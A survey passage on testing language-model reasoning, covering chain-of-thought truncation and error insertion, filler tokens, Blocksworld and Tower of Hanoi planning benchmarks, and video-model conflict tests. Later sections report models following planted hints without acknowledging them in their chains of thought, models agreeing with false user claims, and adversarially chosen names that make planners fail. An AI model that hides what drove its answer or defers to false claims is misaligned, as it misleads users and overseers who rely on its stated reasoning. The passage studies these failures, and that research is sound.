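An experimenter can also keep the beginning of a chain and delete the rest. Lanham and colleagues cut each chain after every sentence and made the model answer from what was left. Averaged over the cut points, roughly 44% of these early answers on AQuA differed from the answer after the full chain, compared with about 2% on the easier ARC questions.

Accuracy alone can mislead about whether a model's written reasoning affects its answers. On LogiQA, the reasoning raised accuracy by just one point, yet about 26% of the early answers differed from the final one. The reasoning must have changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

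If an early answer matches the final one, the model may not have needed the chain, or the part left in may already have contained the decisive step. These chains averaged four sentences, so the calculation could easily be complete by the second or third. Later steps do seem to matter on some tasks. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu et al. (2026) found that when a task combines several steps, a clear signal of the final answer appears in the model's activations only near the end of the chain.

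Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, writing a chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, writing a chain changed the answers more often when the sums were harder. Both results suggest that a model relies most on its chain when it can't easily reach the answer without one.

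### Inserting an error

Researchers can delete part of a model's written reasoning to see whether the model needs it, or insert an error to see whether the model follows it. In an AQuA problem used by Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a fictional population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2% of the population. After a second model changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model being tested continued from the error and got 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

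Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, published a much larger test of this kind in September 2026. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, and the procedure had four steps:

1. The model answered a question with a chain of at least three steps. Jia and Mu kept only the questions it got right.
2. They put an error into one step, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and deleted everything after it.
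3. The model continued from the faulty step until it reached an answer.
4. Another language model compared the continuation with the original and sorted it into one of three outcomes.

Suppose a girl has five apples and buys three more, and the altered step has her buying seven, which makes 12. The possible outcomes are:

- **Silent bypass.** The model carries on with the correct total of eight and doesn't mention the error.
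- **Self-correction.** The model points out that the problem had three apples, not seven, and fixes the total.
- **Error propagation.** The model continues with 12 and gets the final answer wrong.

| Gemma-2-9B (%) | Accuracy before the edits | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

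The split between bypass and self-correction is close to arbitrary. When Jia and Mu gave the judging model four different sets of instructions, bypasses ranged from 4% to 89% of the continuations without error propagation. The last column doesn't depend on those instructions, but its figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two reviewers checked a random sample and found error propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% in the automatic labels. The automatic scoring had marked some correct answers wrong when they were words or option letters. The reviewers found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the three benchmarks keep their order, with smaller gaps.

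Some wrong answers may also come from the interruption itself, since a model that barely solves a problem might fail after any odd edit. Words from the inserted error reappeared more often in continuations with wrong answers, so at least some of those continuations relied on the error. Inserting a harmless sentence in the same place would help show how many wrong answers came from the interruption alone.

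### Difficulty and type of error

The three benchmarks differed in the type of corruption as well as in difficulty. Jia and Mu changed numbers or arithmetic operations on GSM8K, but on the other two they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. To separate the two factors, they then inserted false statements on GSM8K and changed numbers on multistep arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

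| Error propagation (%) | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| False statements | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Both kinds of error did more damage on the harder task, so GSM8K's low rate isn't just a result of how the researchers edited it. In a regression on all their results, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to task difficulty and 0.8% to type of error. But the effect of error type varied by task. Changed numbers did more than three times as much damage as false statements on multistep arithmetic, and slightly less on two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, object counting and true-or-false expressions. An error seems to matter most when the task is hard for the model and the altered step contains something the model needs.

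The comparison within MMLU is cleaner because its subjects share a format and were tested with the same kinds of false statement. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts". Difficulty is measured by this model's accuracy on each subject, so the result doesn't distinguish a hard subject from one the model knows little about.

Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks and propagated more errors: 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, was also less accurate than Gemma on all three, but it propagated only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu suggest that reinforcement learning had given it a habit of checking its work. But distilled models of this kind learn from text written by the larger DeepSeek-R1, so it more likely picked up any such habit by imitation.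 Jia and Mu altered the solution that the model writes after its thinking stage. If the original thinking was still in its context, the model could have taken the correct answer from there, which would also explain the low rates.

### When ignoring an error is the right response

Jia and Mu call a chain "decorative" when the model gets the right answer despite an error inserted into it. But a careful person who saw seven apples in the working and three in the question would also go back to three. The model still had the question and could write as many new steps as it needed. In one of their examples, the inserted step evaluates "not true" as true. The model then reworks the whole expression with the correct value and gets the right answer. That continuation is also written reasoning, so the 94.5% bypass rate on GSM8K doesn't show that the model could answer without written reasoning.

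Sometimes the error doesn't matter to the answer. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, examined an existing collection of reasoning chains, each with one altered step. In a chain about wearing sandals in snow, the altered step made snow warm and sticky, but the next step still had the wearer's feet getting cold and wet. The language model they used as a judge rated more than half of the edits as too weak to justify a new answer. An experimenter who expected every edit to change the answer would greatly overestimate how often the models ignored their chains.

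Following an error can be a sign that a model uses its written steps. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve equations. One version wrote out the current equation after every operation, and another listed only the operations. The researchers then randomly replaced some operations with others, such as "add 5 to both sides", that a model can undo later. When each operation had a 20% chance of being replaced, the version that wrote out the equations got 333 answers right, and the version that listed only operations got 473. Without replacements, writing out the equations made the model more accurate, while listing only the operations was no better than training it to answer without any steps. The version that listed only operations coped well with damage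 to its chain because it had been getting little benefit from the chain.

These edits cannot show that a chain describes how the model reached its answer. If changing a step changes the answer, the step mattered, but the text may still omit other influences, as studies that plant hints in the question have found. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to check how their model reasoned. The most detailed error tests also use models with at most 9 billion parameters. Larger models may ignore more inserted errors because they can solve more of the problems without the chain.

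### Replacing the chain with filler

Removing a chain takes away its content and also the extra computation that a model performs while processing more tokens. Replacing it with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, removes only the content. If $A$ is accuracy under each condition, the total benefit of a chain splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{chain}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{filler}} - A_{\text{none}}) + (A_{\text{chain}} - A_{\text{filler}})$$

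The first bracketed term estimates the benefit of extra computation, and the second estimates the benefit of the written content. This split is valid only if the filler doesn't itself disrupt the model's performance. The same concern applies to C3D's frozen clips.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that replacing a model's written reasoning with dots gave no benefit over answering directly. Accuracy fell slightly on some tests, perhaps because long rows of dots were unfamiliar. Rewording the reasoning hardly changed accuracy, so its benefit was unlikely to come from a code hidden in the exact wording. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and colleagues, 2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use filler such as dots, but only with training designed for the task.

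Some large models now benefit from filler without such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two open models on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these sums from 54% to about 72%. On systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well on the sums, while scrambled sequences helped less. With 500 numbers of filler, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. But just ten numbers lowered its score on another test by 14 points.

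Filler might help only because language models are sensitive to many kinds of changes in a prompt, so Brauer and colleagues looked at what happened inside the models. They converted the activations at each dot into the token they most favoured. On questions that asked for the sum of two facts, such as two atomic numbers, the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the total was missing.

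They then replaced the stored activations at the dots with those from a different question. On the Mozart type of sum, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The activations at the dots therefore influenced the answer but seldom determined it alone.

The same technique gives some evidence about ordinary chains of thought. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working for the equations, each intermediate value became visible in its activations just before the model wrote it down, so the written steps seemed to match the internal computation in that case. With dots in place of written steps, the values were spread across the row of dots in a pattern closer to the model's usual computation without a chain.

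## Tests of planning

A single-frame baseline shows how much of a video test a model can pass without following events through time. The equivalent for a planning test is a procedure that picks each action by applying a fixed rule to the current state and the goal, without comparing where different actions would lead. If such a procedure can pass the test, a language model that passes it may not have planned either.

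### Blocksworld without looking ahead

Blocksworld is the classic toy problem of automated planning. Blocks stand in towers on a table, and the task is to rearrange them into other towers by moving one block at a time. A block can move only when nothing is on top of it, and the table has room for every block. The problem below extends an example from Gupta and Nau's *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (1991).

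| | Towers, from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| Start | A–B–C, D–E–F |
| Goal | A–E–B, D–C, F |

A short program can solve any Blocksworld problem in two stages:

1. Move every block that isn't in its final position to the table. A block is in its final position if everything below it is already as the goal requires.
2. Build the goal towers from the bottom up.

In the example, C and F are already in place. The program moves A, B, D and E to the table, then puts E on B, A on E and D on C, which makes seven moves. The shortest plan has five: A and B to the table, then D onto C, E onto B, and A onto E.

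A table-first plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. Gupta and Nau prove this by noting that every misplaced block must move at least once in any plan, and the program moves none of them more than twice. The bound depends on the program leaving correctly placed blocks alone. Suppose a tower of ten blocks is right except that the top one belongs on the table. The shortest plan is one move, but a program that took the whole tower down and rebuilt it would need 17. For that cruder program, Gupta and Nau (1992) give only a limit of two moves per block in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*.

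The two-stage program's plans are usually much shorter than its guarantee allows. Slaney and Thiébaux (2001) found in *Blocks World Revisited* that, on random problems, the program's plans were on average only about 1.2 times as long as the shortest ones. So even a fairly short, valid Blocksworld plan doesn't show that a model looked ahead.

Shortest plans are better evidence. At the start of the example, neither A nor D can go straight to its final position. A belongs on E, which isn't in place yet, and D belongs on C, which is covered. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock, and the way out is to put one of the blocks on the table for a while. If there are $p$ blocks, $q$ of them are already in place, and $r$ is the smallest number of moves needed to break all the deadlocks, then

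$$\text{length of the shortest plan} = p - q + r$$

which here is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. Moving A first leads to a five-move plan, while moving D first leads to at least six. In larger problems, one move can break several deadlocks at once, and the difficulty lies in finding the smallest set of moves that breaks them all. This makes finding the shortest plan NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every problem.

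Finding one shortest plan could still be luck, because a program that makes a useful move whenever one is available and breaks deadlocks at random would find the five-move plan half the time. A test therefore needs many problems with many overlapping deadlocks. According to Slaney and Thiébaux, the hardest problems with 100 blocks have about 10 to 20 towers. Problems with more towers have few deadlocks, while the deadlocks in problems with fewer towers are small.

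### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

*PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, tests language models on Blocksworld. Its Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, according to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). Moving a block takes two steps, picking it up and putting it down, and no problem needs more than 16 steps.

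A computer can check the answers without an answer key. The problems have a formal version in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. The checker starts from the initial state and applies the plan's actions in order, updating the state after each one. It rejects the plan if an action isn't allowed in the current state or if the final state doesn't meet the goal. Any valid plan passes, including one produced by the table-first procedure.

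Even so, GPT-4 did poorly on most of the Blocksworld tests, and *PlanBench* called the models of the time "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change".

Those models might also have been relying on familiar words, since a text that mentions picking up a block usually goes on to mention holding it. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the logic of the problem and replaces the words. These are some of the replacements that *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists:

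| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up | attack |
| put down | succumb |
| stack | overcome |
| unstack | feast |
| the hand is empty | harmony |
| A is on top of B | A craves B |

The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) describes the renamed version as a way to test whether the original problems had leaked into a model's training data. The table-first procedure works just as well after the renaming. A high score on Mystery Blocksworld therefore shows that a model can do without the familiar words, but it doesn't show whether the model looks ahead.

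In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, a language model trained to produce plans solved none of the renamed problems. It tended to ignore the new vocabulary and answer with actions from ordinary Blocksworld. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, did far better. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that it solved 247 of 600 Mystery problems after seeing one example, and 224 of 600 when the new names were random. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

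### Harder problems and newer models

Models have improved greatly since then. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a program called VAL checked the plans. The researchers also ran every task with random strings in place of the names. For comparison, they allowed up to 30 minutes per task for three classical planners, which are programs that search through possible sequences of actions.

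| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were disguised, and stronger models have come out since. Its chains of thought show that it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure, for example identifying a puzzle about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban. This happened in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to explain the model's success, because it lost seven tasks in each group. The token limit may explain some of the losses, since the model wrote longer chains for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

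It is less clear how much of this success required looking ahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 29, but the table-first program, which never looks ahead, would have solved all 45. Classical planners are designed for any domain and don't have this strategy built in, so a model could beat them without looking ahead. Corrêa and colleagues report that the model's chains of thought often follow the table-first strategy. The model may have considered other strategies first, but a valid plan can't show whether it did. Experiments on a model's activations are better suited to finding out.

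Other domains have easy strategies too. In Miconic, a lift has to take passengers to their floors, and fetching them one at a time always works. GPT-5 found a valid plan with 1,729 steps. The classical planner LAMA solved all 45 Miconic tasks, and its longest plan had 1,438 steps. GPT-5's plan was therefore at least 291 steps longer than necessary. Writing 1,729 steps without an error is impressive, but it mainly requires accuracy.

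Sokoban is a better test of planning. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless move can make the task impossible. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks with ordinary names and 14 with random strings, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Some tasks have only one box, so the experimenter would still need to run a simple baseline before treating success as evidence of looking ahead.

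### Names chosen to mislead

A new name can be meaningless, like a random string, or it can suggest the wrong meaning. A hypothetical example is calling the action of picking something up "release". Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. They rewarded it when a DeepSeek model produced a wrong plan, and gave it a further reward for names far in meaning from the originals. They then tested the names on three simple tasks: going to an object, fetching a key to unlock a door, and Blocksworld.

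| Valid plans (%) | Ordinary names | Random words | Misleading names, untrained model | Misleading names, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1:** go to object | 97 | 94 | 57 | 29 |
| Unlock | 83 | 73 | 63 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 89 | 56 | 55 | 33 |
| **o4-mini:** go to object | 100 | 94 | 77 | 60 |
| Unlock | 93 | 57 | 70 | 16 |
| Blocksworld | 92 | 44 | 72 | 40 |

The last column gives scores for the most harmful names found by a search, so it overstates the effect of ordinary renaming. In Blocksworld, though, o4-mini did almost as badly with random words. Many of the failures were also easy to repair. When a checker pointed out R1's errors and R1 could try again, for three rounds in all, its score on Blocksworld with the most harmful names rose from 33% to 76%.

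Obadinma and Zhu then asked R1 to work out what the misleading names meant. It recovered most of the meanings, even for sets of names that had made it fail. When they rewrote the tasks using R1's own translations, its plans were mostly valid. R1 could therefore decode the names and solve the tasks separately, but often failed when it had to do both at once. It also seemed to check its work less when the names misled it. On the object task, its chains contained about 4 expressions such as "wait" when the trained model's names misled it, compared with about 34 when they did not.

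### The Illusion of Thinking

A dispute in 2025 exposed a different difficulty with long puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be lengthened step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

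Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight or nine disks for DeepSeek-R1. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

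Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. One objection was that a full solution can exceed the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. In a corrected version, Lawsen concedes that this can't explain a collapse at eight disks, but suggests that models stop early to avoid very long answers. A follow-up, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), found that no Tower of Hanoi answer reached its 30,000-token limit and concluded that limits were not the main cause of failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

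The objection to River Crossing is much stronger. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also points out. A model that correctly called it impossible would have scored zero, the same as one that broke the rules. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases too. They reply that most models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists and takes only 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule by about the fourth move. These early failures are the study's best evidence of a weakness in planning, because a slip in a very long answer can't explain them.

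Slips can explain much of the Tower of Hanoi result. Suppose a model gets 99% of its moves right, whatever the size of the puzzle. It will complete a puzzle without error with probability

$$0.99^{\,2^n - 1}$$

which is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and almost zero for ten. With ten disks, its first error would come at around move 100 on average, which is roughly where Shojaee and colleagues found it. So accuracy can collapse suddenly even if the model's ability doesn't. This simple account doesn't fit everything, since Claude solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles and sometimes failed earlier with 12 disks than with ten. Shojaee and colleagues also found that R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, but a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

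Lawsen's most useful point is that a long puzzle isn't necessarily a hard one. The Tower of Hanoi can be solved without looking ahead. Every other move takes the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction and going from the last peg back to the first. Each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is. This produces the shortest solution if the direction is right, which depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. A perfect answer is therefore no evidence that a model looked ahead, and it may fail only because it lost track of where it was in the procedure.

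One of Shojaee and colleagues' own experiments supports this reading. When they gave models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The algorithm should have helped if the models had been failing to find a plan, so they were evidently failing to carry one out.

Lawsen tried to separate the two by asking for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. But the program is a standard exercise that a model could easily have memorised, so writing it doesn't show planning either.

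### Retrieval or a handicap

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati interpret the failures of ordinary language models on PlanBench as a limit of "approximate retrieval", meaning that the models adapt plans similar to ones in their training data. Mystery Blocksworld changes the names used in Blocksworld but keeps the logic, so on their view a model that worked from the logic should have coped. Another view is that renaming would handicap people too. Someone who has to remember that "feast" means lifting one object off another will work more slowly and make more mistakes, as they would when adding in base 9.

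The evidence suggests that each side is right about some models. The trained planner that answered Mystery problems with ordinary Blocksworld actions was clearly reproducing what it had learned. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss is so small that it is very hard to explain that way. R1's results with misleading names look more like a handicap, since it could do both parts of the job separately. But neither Corrêa and colleagues nor Obadinma and Zhu tested people, so we don't know how large a loss would be normal for a person.

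Several controls would help to settle the matter:

- **A dictionary.** Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati point out that a model able to combine reasoning steps should do much better on Mystery Blocksworld if it receives the translation of every term. Obadinma and Zhu's experiment comes close, but they rewrote the whole task, so R1 no longer had to apply the translation while planning.
- **People.** Volunteers would solve the same problems with ordinary and new names, with pencil and paper and the same dictionary. The useful comparison is between their loss and the model's.
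- **New rules with the old words.** The table could have room for only three towers. Gupta and Nau note that valid plans are still easy to find when space on the table is limited, but that they require a different method. A model that had only memorised the table-first strategy would keep putting blocks where there was no room.

Shojaee and colleagues' Blocks World puzzle allowed only three stacks, and DeepSeek-R1 solved the four-block version in 44.1% of attempts. That is about half the score of a later version of R1 on ordinary Blocksworld in Obadinma and Zhu's study. The prompts and model versions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Counting how many of the wrong plans would have been valid if more stacks were allowed would be more informative.

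None of these controls tests for looking ahead. For that, an experimenter could use matched pairs with the same starting position and different goals:

| Start: A–B–C, D–E–F | Goal | First move of the shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | A–E–B, D–C, F | A to the table |
| Problem 2 | D–B–E, A–F, C | D to the table |

The table-first program takes seven moves on each problem, two more than necessary. A program that breaks deadlocks at random finds the shortest plan for each problem half the time, and for both in a quarter of pairs. A model would have to do much better than that over many pairs. The problems would also have to be larger than these two, for which a simple rule is enough to find the shortest plan: start with the block that must end up above something it already covers.

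## Finding out which information a model uses

In a conflict test, an experimenter makes two kinds of information point to different answers and checks which answer the model gives, as Zhou and colleagues did with people and backgrounds. Such tests can also distinguish between kinds of information that a viewer would never notice.

### Frames against position codes

A video language model can work out the order of frames in at least three ways. The frames arrive in sequence, many models also receive written timestamps, and each token has a position code, a number that the network uses when it relates tokens to one another. In a normal video, all three agree. Rahman made them disagree, using a manipulation that Shi and colleagues had introduced:

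1. The frames run backwards, but each frame keeps the position code it had in the original video. If a background turned from pink to blue, the frames now show it turning from blue to pink, while the position codes still put the pink frames first.
2. The model answers the usual question about the clip.
3. The experimenter scores the answer twice, against the correct answer for the original clip (the forward answer) and the correct answer for the reversed clip (the reversed answer).

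The table shows results for two open models with 8 billion parameters each on two TVBench tasks. Chance accuracy is 25% on the direction of movement task and 50% on the change of scene task.

| Share of answers (%) | Original clip: forward answer | Reversed clip, codes agree: reversed answer | Conflict: reversed answer | Conflict: forward answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direction of movement:** Qwen3-VL | 38 | 79 | 65 | 5 |
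| Molmo2 | 69 | 60 | 8 | 67 |
| **Change of scene:** Qwen3-VL | 87 | 77 | 69 | 32 |
| Molmo2 | 85 | 78 | 15 | 85 |

Qwen3-VL mostly followed the frames, while Molmo2 followed the position codes. The usual measures don't reveal this difference. On TempCompass, the two models score similarly, and both gain about 20 points when given the full video instead of one frame.

On the movement questions, Qwen3-VL's forward score fell from 38% to 5%. That score alone doesn't show whether the model followed the reversed frames or whether the conflict led it to pick any of the other three options. The model chose the reversed answer 65% of the time, which shows that it usually followed the frames.

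A steady forward score is also ambiguous. Molmo2 scored 69% on the original clips and 67% in the conflict, and a model that ignored order could get the same scores. But when the frames ran backwards and the position codes agreed with them, Molmo2 gave the reversed answer 60% of the time. That condition differed from the conflict only in its position codes, so the position codes must have caused the answers to flip.

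Rahman also ran the opposite conflict, with normal frames and reversed position codes, on TempCompass questions about changes in properties such as colour. Molmo2's accuracy fell from 97% to 37%, while Qwen3-VL's fell only from 97% to 90%. Both model families are about equally prone to describing reversed events as if they ran forwards, so that habit can't explain why they differ.

The evidence is stronger for Molmo2 than for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL did much better on reversed movement than on the original clips, which suggests that it favours some answers regardless of the video. On the TempCompass questions, it still gave the forward answer 55% of the time in the main conflict. Rahman attributes this to questions that a single frame can answer. On the 76 questions that Qwen3-VL answered correctly with the full video but not with one frame, reversed answers led by 24 points, but the confidence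 interval ran from 1 to 45. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the lead was about 1 point. The written timestamps also matched the order the frames appeared in, so a model that relied on the timestamps would have seemed to follow the frames.

Rahman then copied activations from an ordered clip into a run with shuffled frames, a technique called activation patching, and this repaired the damage from shuffling. For most models, patching the input to the language model was enough. Qwen3-VL needed patching in the first three layers, because it receives further visual information there. However, patching can't show which information a model uses in the conflict, because the copied activations don't contain the position codes, which the network applies again in every layer.

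The conflict test requires access to a model's internals, and all the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Frames and position codes never disagree in ordinary use, so the results don't predict how often either model will make mistakes on normal videos.

### Video against text and expectations

Other conflict tests require only a way to send a model videos and questions. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) uses videos that conflict with false claims, familiar recipes and the expectation that time runs forwards.

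In the test of false claims, a user who claims to be a video expert describes something that didn't happen and asks whether it is true. For example, the user might say somebody poured milk out of a bowl when the video shows them pouring it in. People rejected 89.6% of the claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%. The other ten models rejected between 25.5% and 48.1%, below the 50% expected by chance.

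These ten models evidently tend to agree, but every claim in the test was false, so a model that answers yes to everything would score zero without deferring to users. Adding an equal number of true claims would separate deference from a general tendency to answer yes. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that they lack this control. Its absence also affects their finding that Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% of claims before it was trained to follow instructions and 29.1% afterward. The training may have made the model more deferential to users, or just more likely to answer yes.

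The recipe test uses cooking videos rearranged so that, for example, the cook serves the food before cooking it. People answered 94.9% of the questions about these videos correctly, compared with 69.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24.5% for GPT-5-nano. Across these videos and others that were blank or unrelated to the question, 56–70% of each model's wrong answers matched the usual order of the recipe, compared with 2.6% of people's wrong answers.

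A model may fail such a test because it never extracted the relevant information from the video, or because it didn't use what it extracted. To tell these apart, Sethuraman and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A classifier using the vision encoder's output was right 73.1% of the time about whether a clip ran forwards or backwards, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was still 67.9% at layer 9 of the language model but only 51.4% at layer 18. Accuracy for the direction of camera movement did not exceed 39.3% at any stage, where chance is 25%.

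The researchers conclude that the model's expectations override its information about the direction of time, and that the model barely represents camera movement. The conclusion about time is less certain because, inside the language model, the classifier used only the last visual token, and information about direction may have moved to other tokens.

They also compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's next-word probabilities for a real video and for random noise, using the same kind of measure as the temporal divergence score. The difference was 1.98 with a neutral prompt and 0.10 with a prompt that strongly suggested an answer, so in this one model the video had almost no influence on the probabilities under the second prompt.

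### Planted hints

Researchers can run a similar test on language models by adding a hint at a wrong answer to a question. They then check whether the model follows the hint and whether its chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that hints such as an expert's suggested answer could change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

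Young extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, in four steps:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint at a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a line of metadata that gives the option as the official answer.
3. If its answer changes to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
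4. For those cases, Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges relying on the hint.

The hints changed 20% to 45% of the answers, depending on the model. When they did, the chains acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time overall, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging differed, and the model version may have differed too.

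The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on the choice of judge. Young also used a method that accepted certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent the remaining chains to three other models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this method counted 97.3% of the hints as acknowledged, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. The two methods differ in how they treat chains that mention the professor but then argue for the answer on other grounds.

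Some of the unacknowledged hints may have had no effect. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it for unrelated reasons and happen to choose the hinted option. The model would then have no reason to mention the hint in its chain of thought. Asking each question several times with and without the hint would show how often this happens.

Models acknowledged hints much less often in their final replies than in their chains of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its reply, and the reverse happened in only 0.5%. Young found a similar gap and describes it as suppression. That term seems too strong, because Young's prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves little room to explain the choice.

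*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being false. In that study, sampling more chains for each question made it much more likely that at least one would mention a professor's hint, but it hardly helped for hints in metadata.

It also matters how much work a model must do to use the hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), which covers eleven models, concludes that chains of thought can still be monitored when a model needs computation to be unfaithful. Copying a planted letter takes no computation, and in some runs a model gave the letter after an empty chain. In others the model said in its chain that it was using the hint: "Given that the answer is B according to the metadata, I'll go with B". Tests with simple hints therefore cover the cases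 in which a model has least need to write anything down, and may exaggerate how much chains leave out on problems that a model can't solve without a chain.

Researchers can also measure a hint's influence without reading the chain at all. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, asked three small models the same questions hundreds of times, with and without a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". If $p$ is the probability of the hinted option without the hint and $p'$ is its probability with the hint, they measure the shift as

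$$\Delta = \log\frac{p'}{1-p'} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The average shift was about the same whether the option started at 10%, 90% or anywhere between. A shift of 1 would raise a probability of 30% to 54% and one of 80% to 92%. A professor's opinion had more effect than a friend's or a dog's, which had about equal effects.

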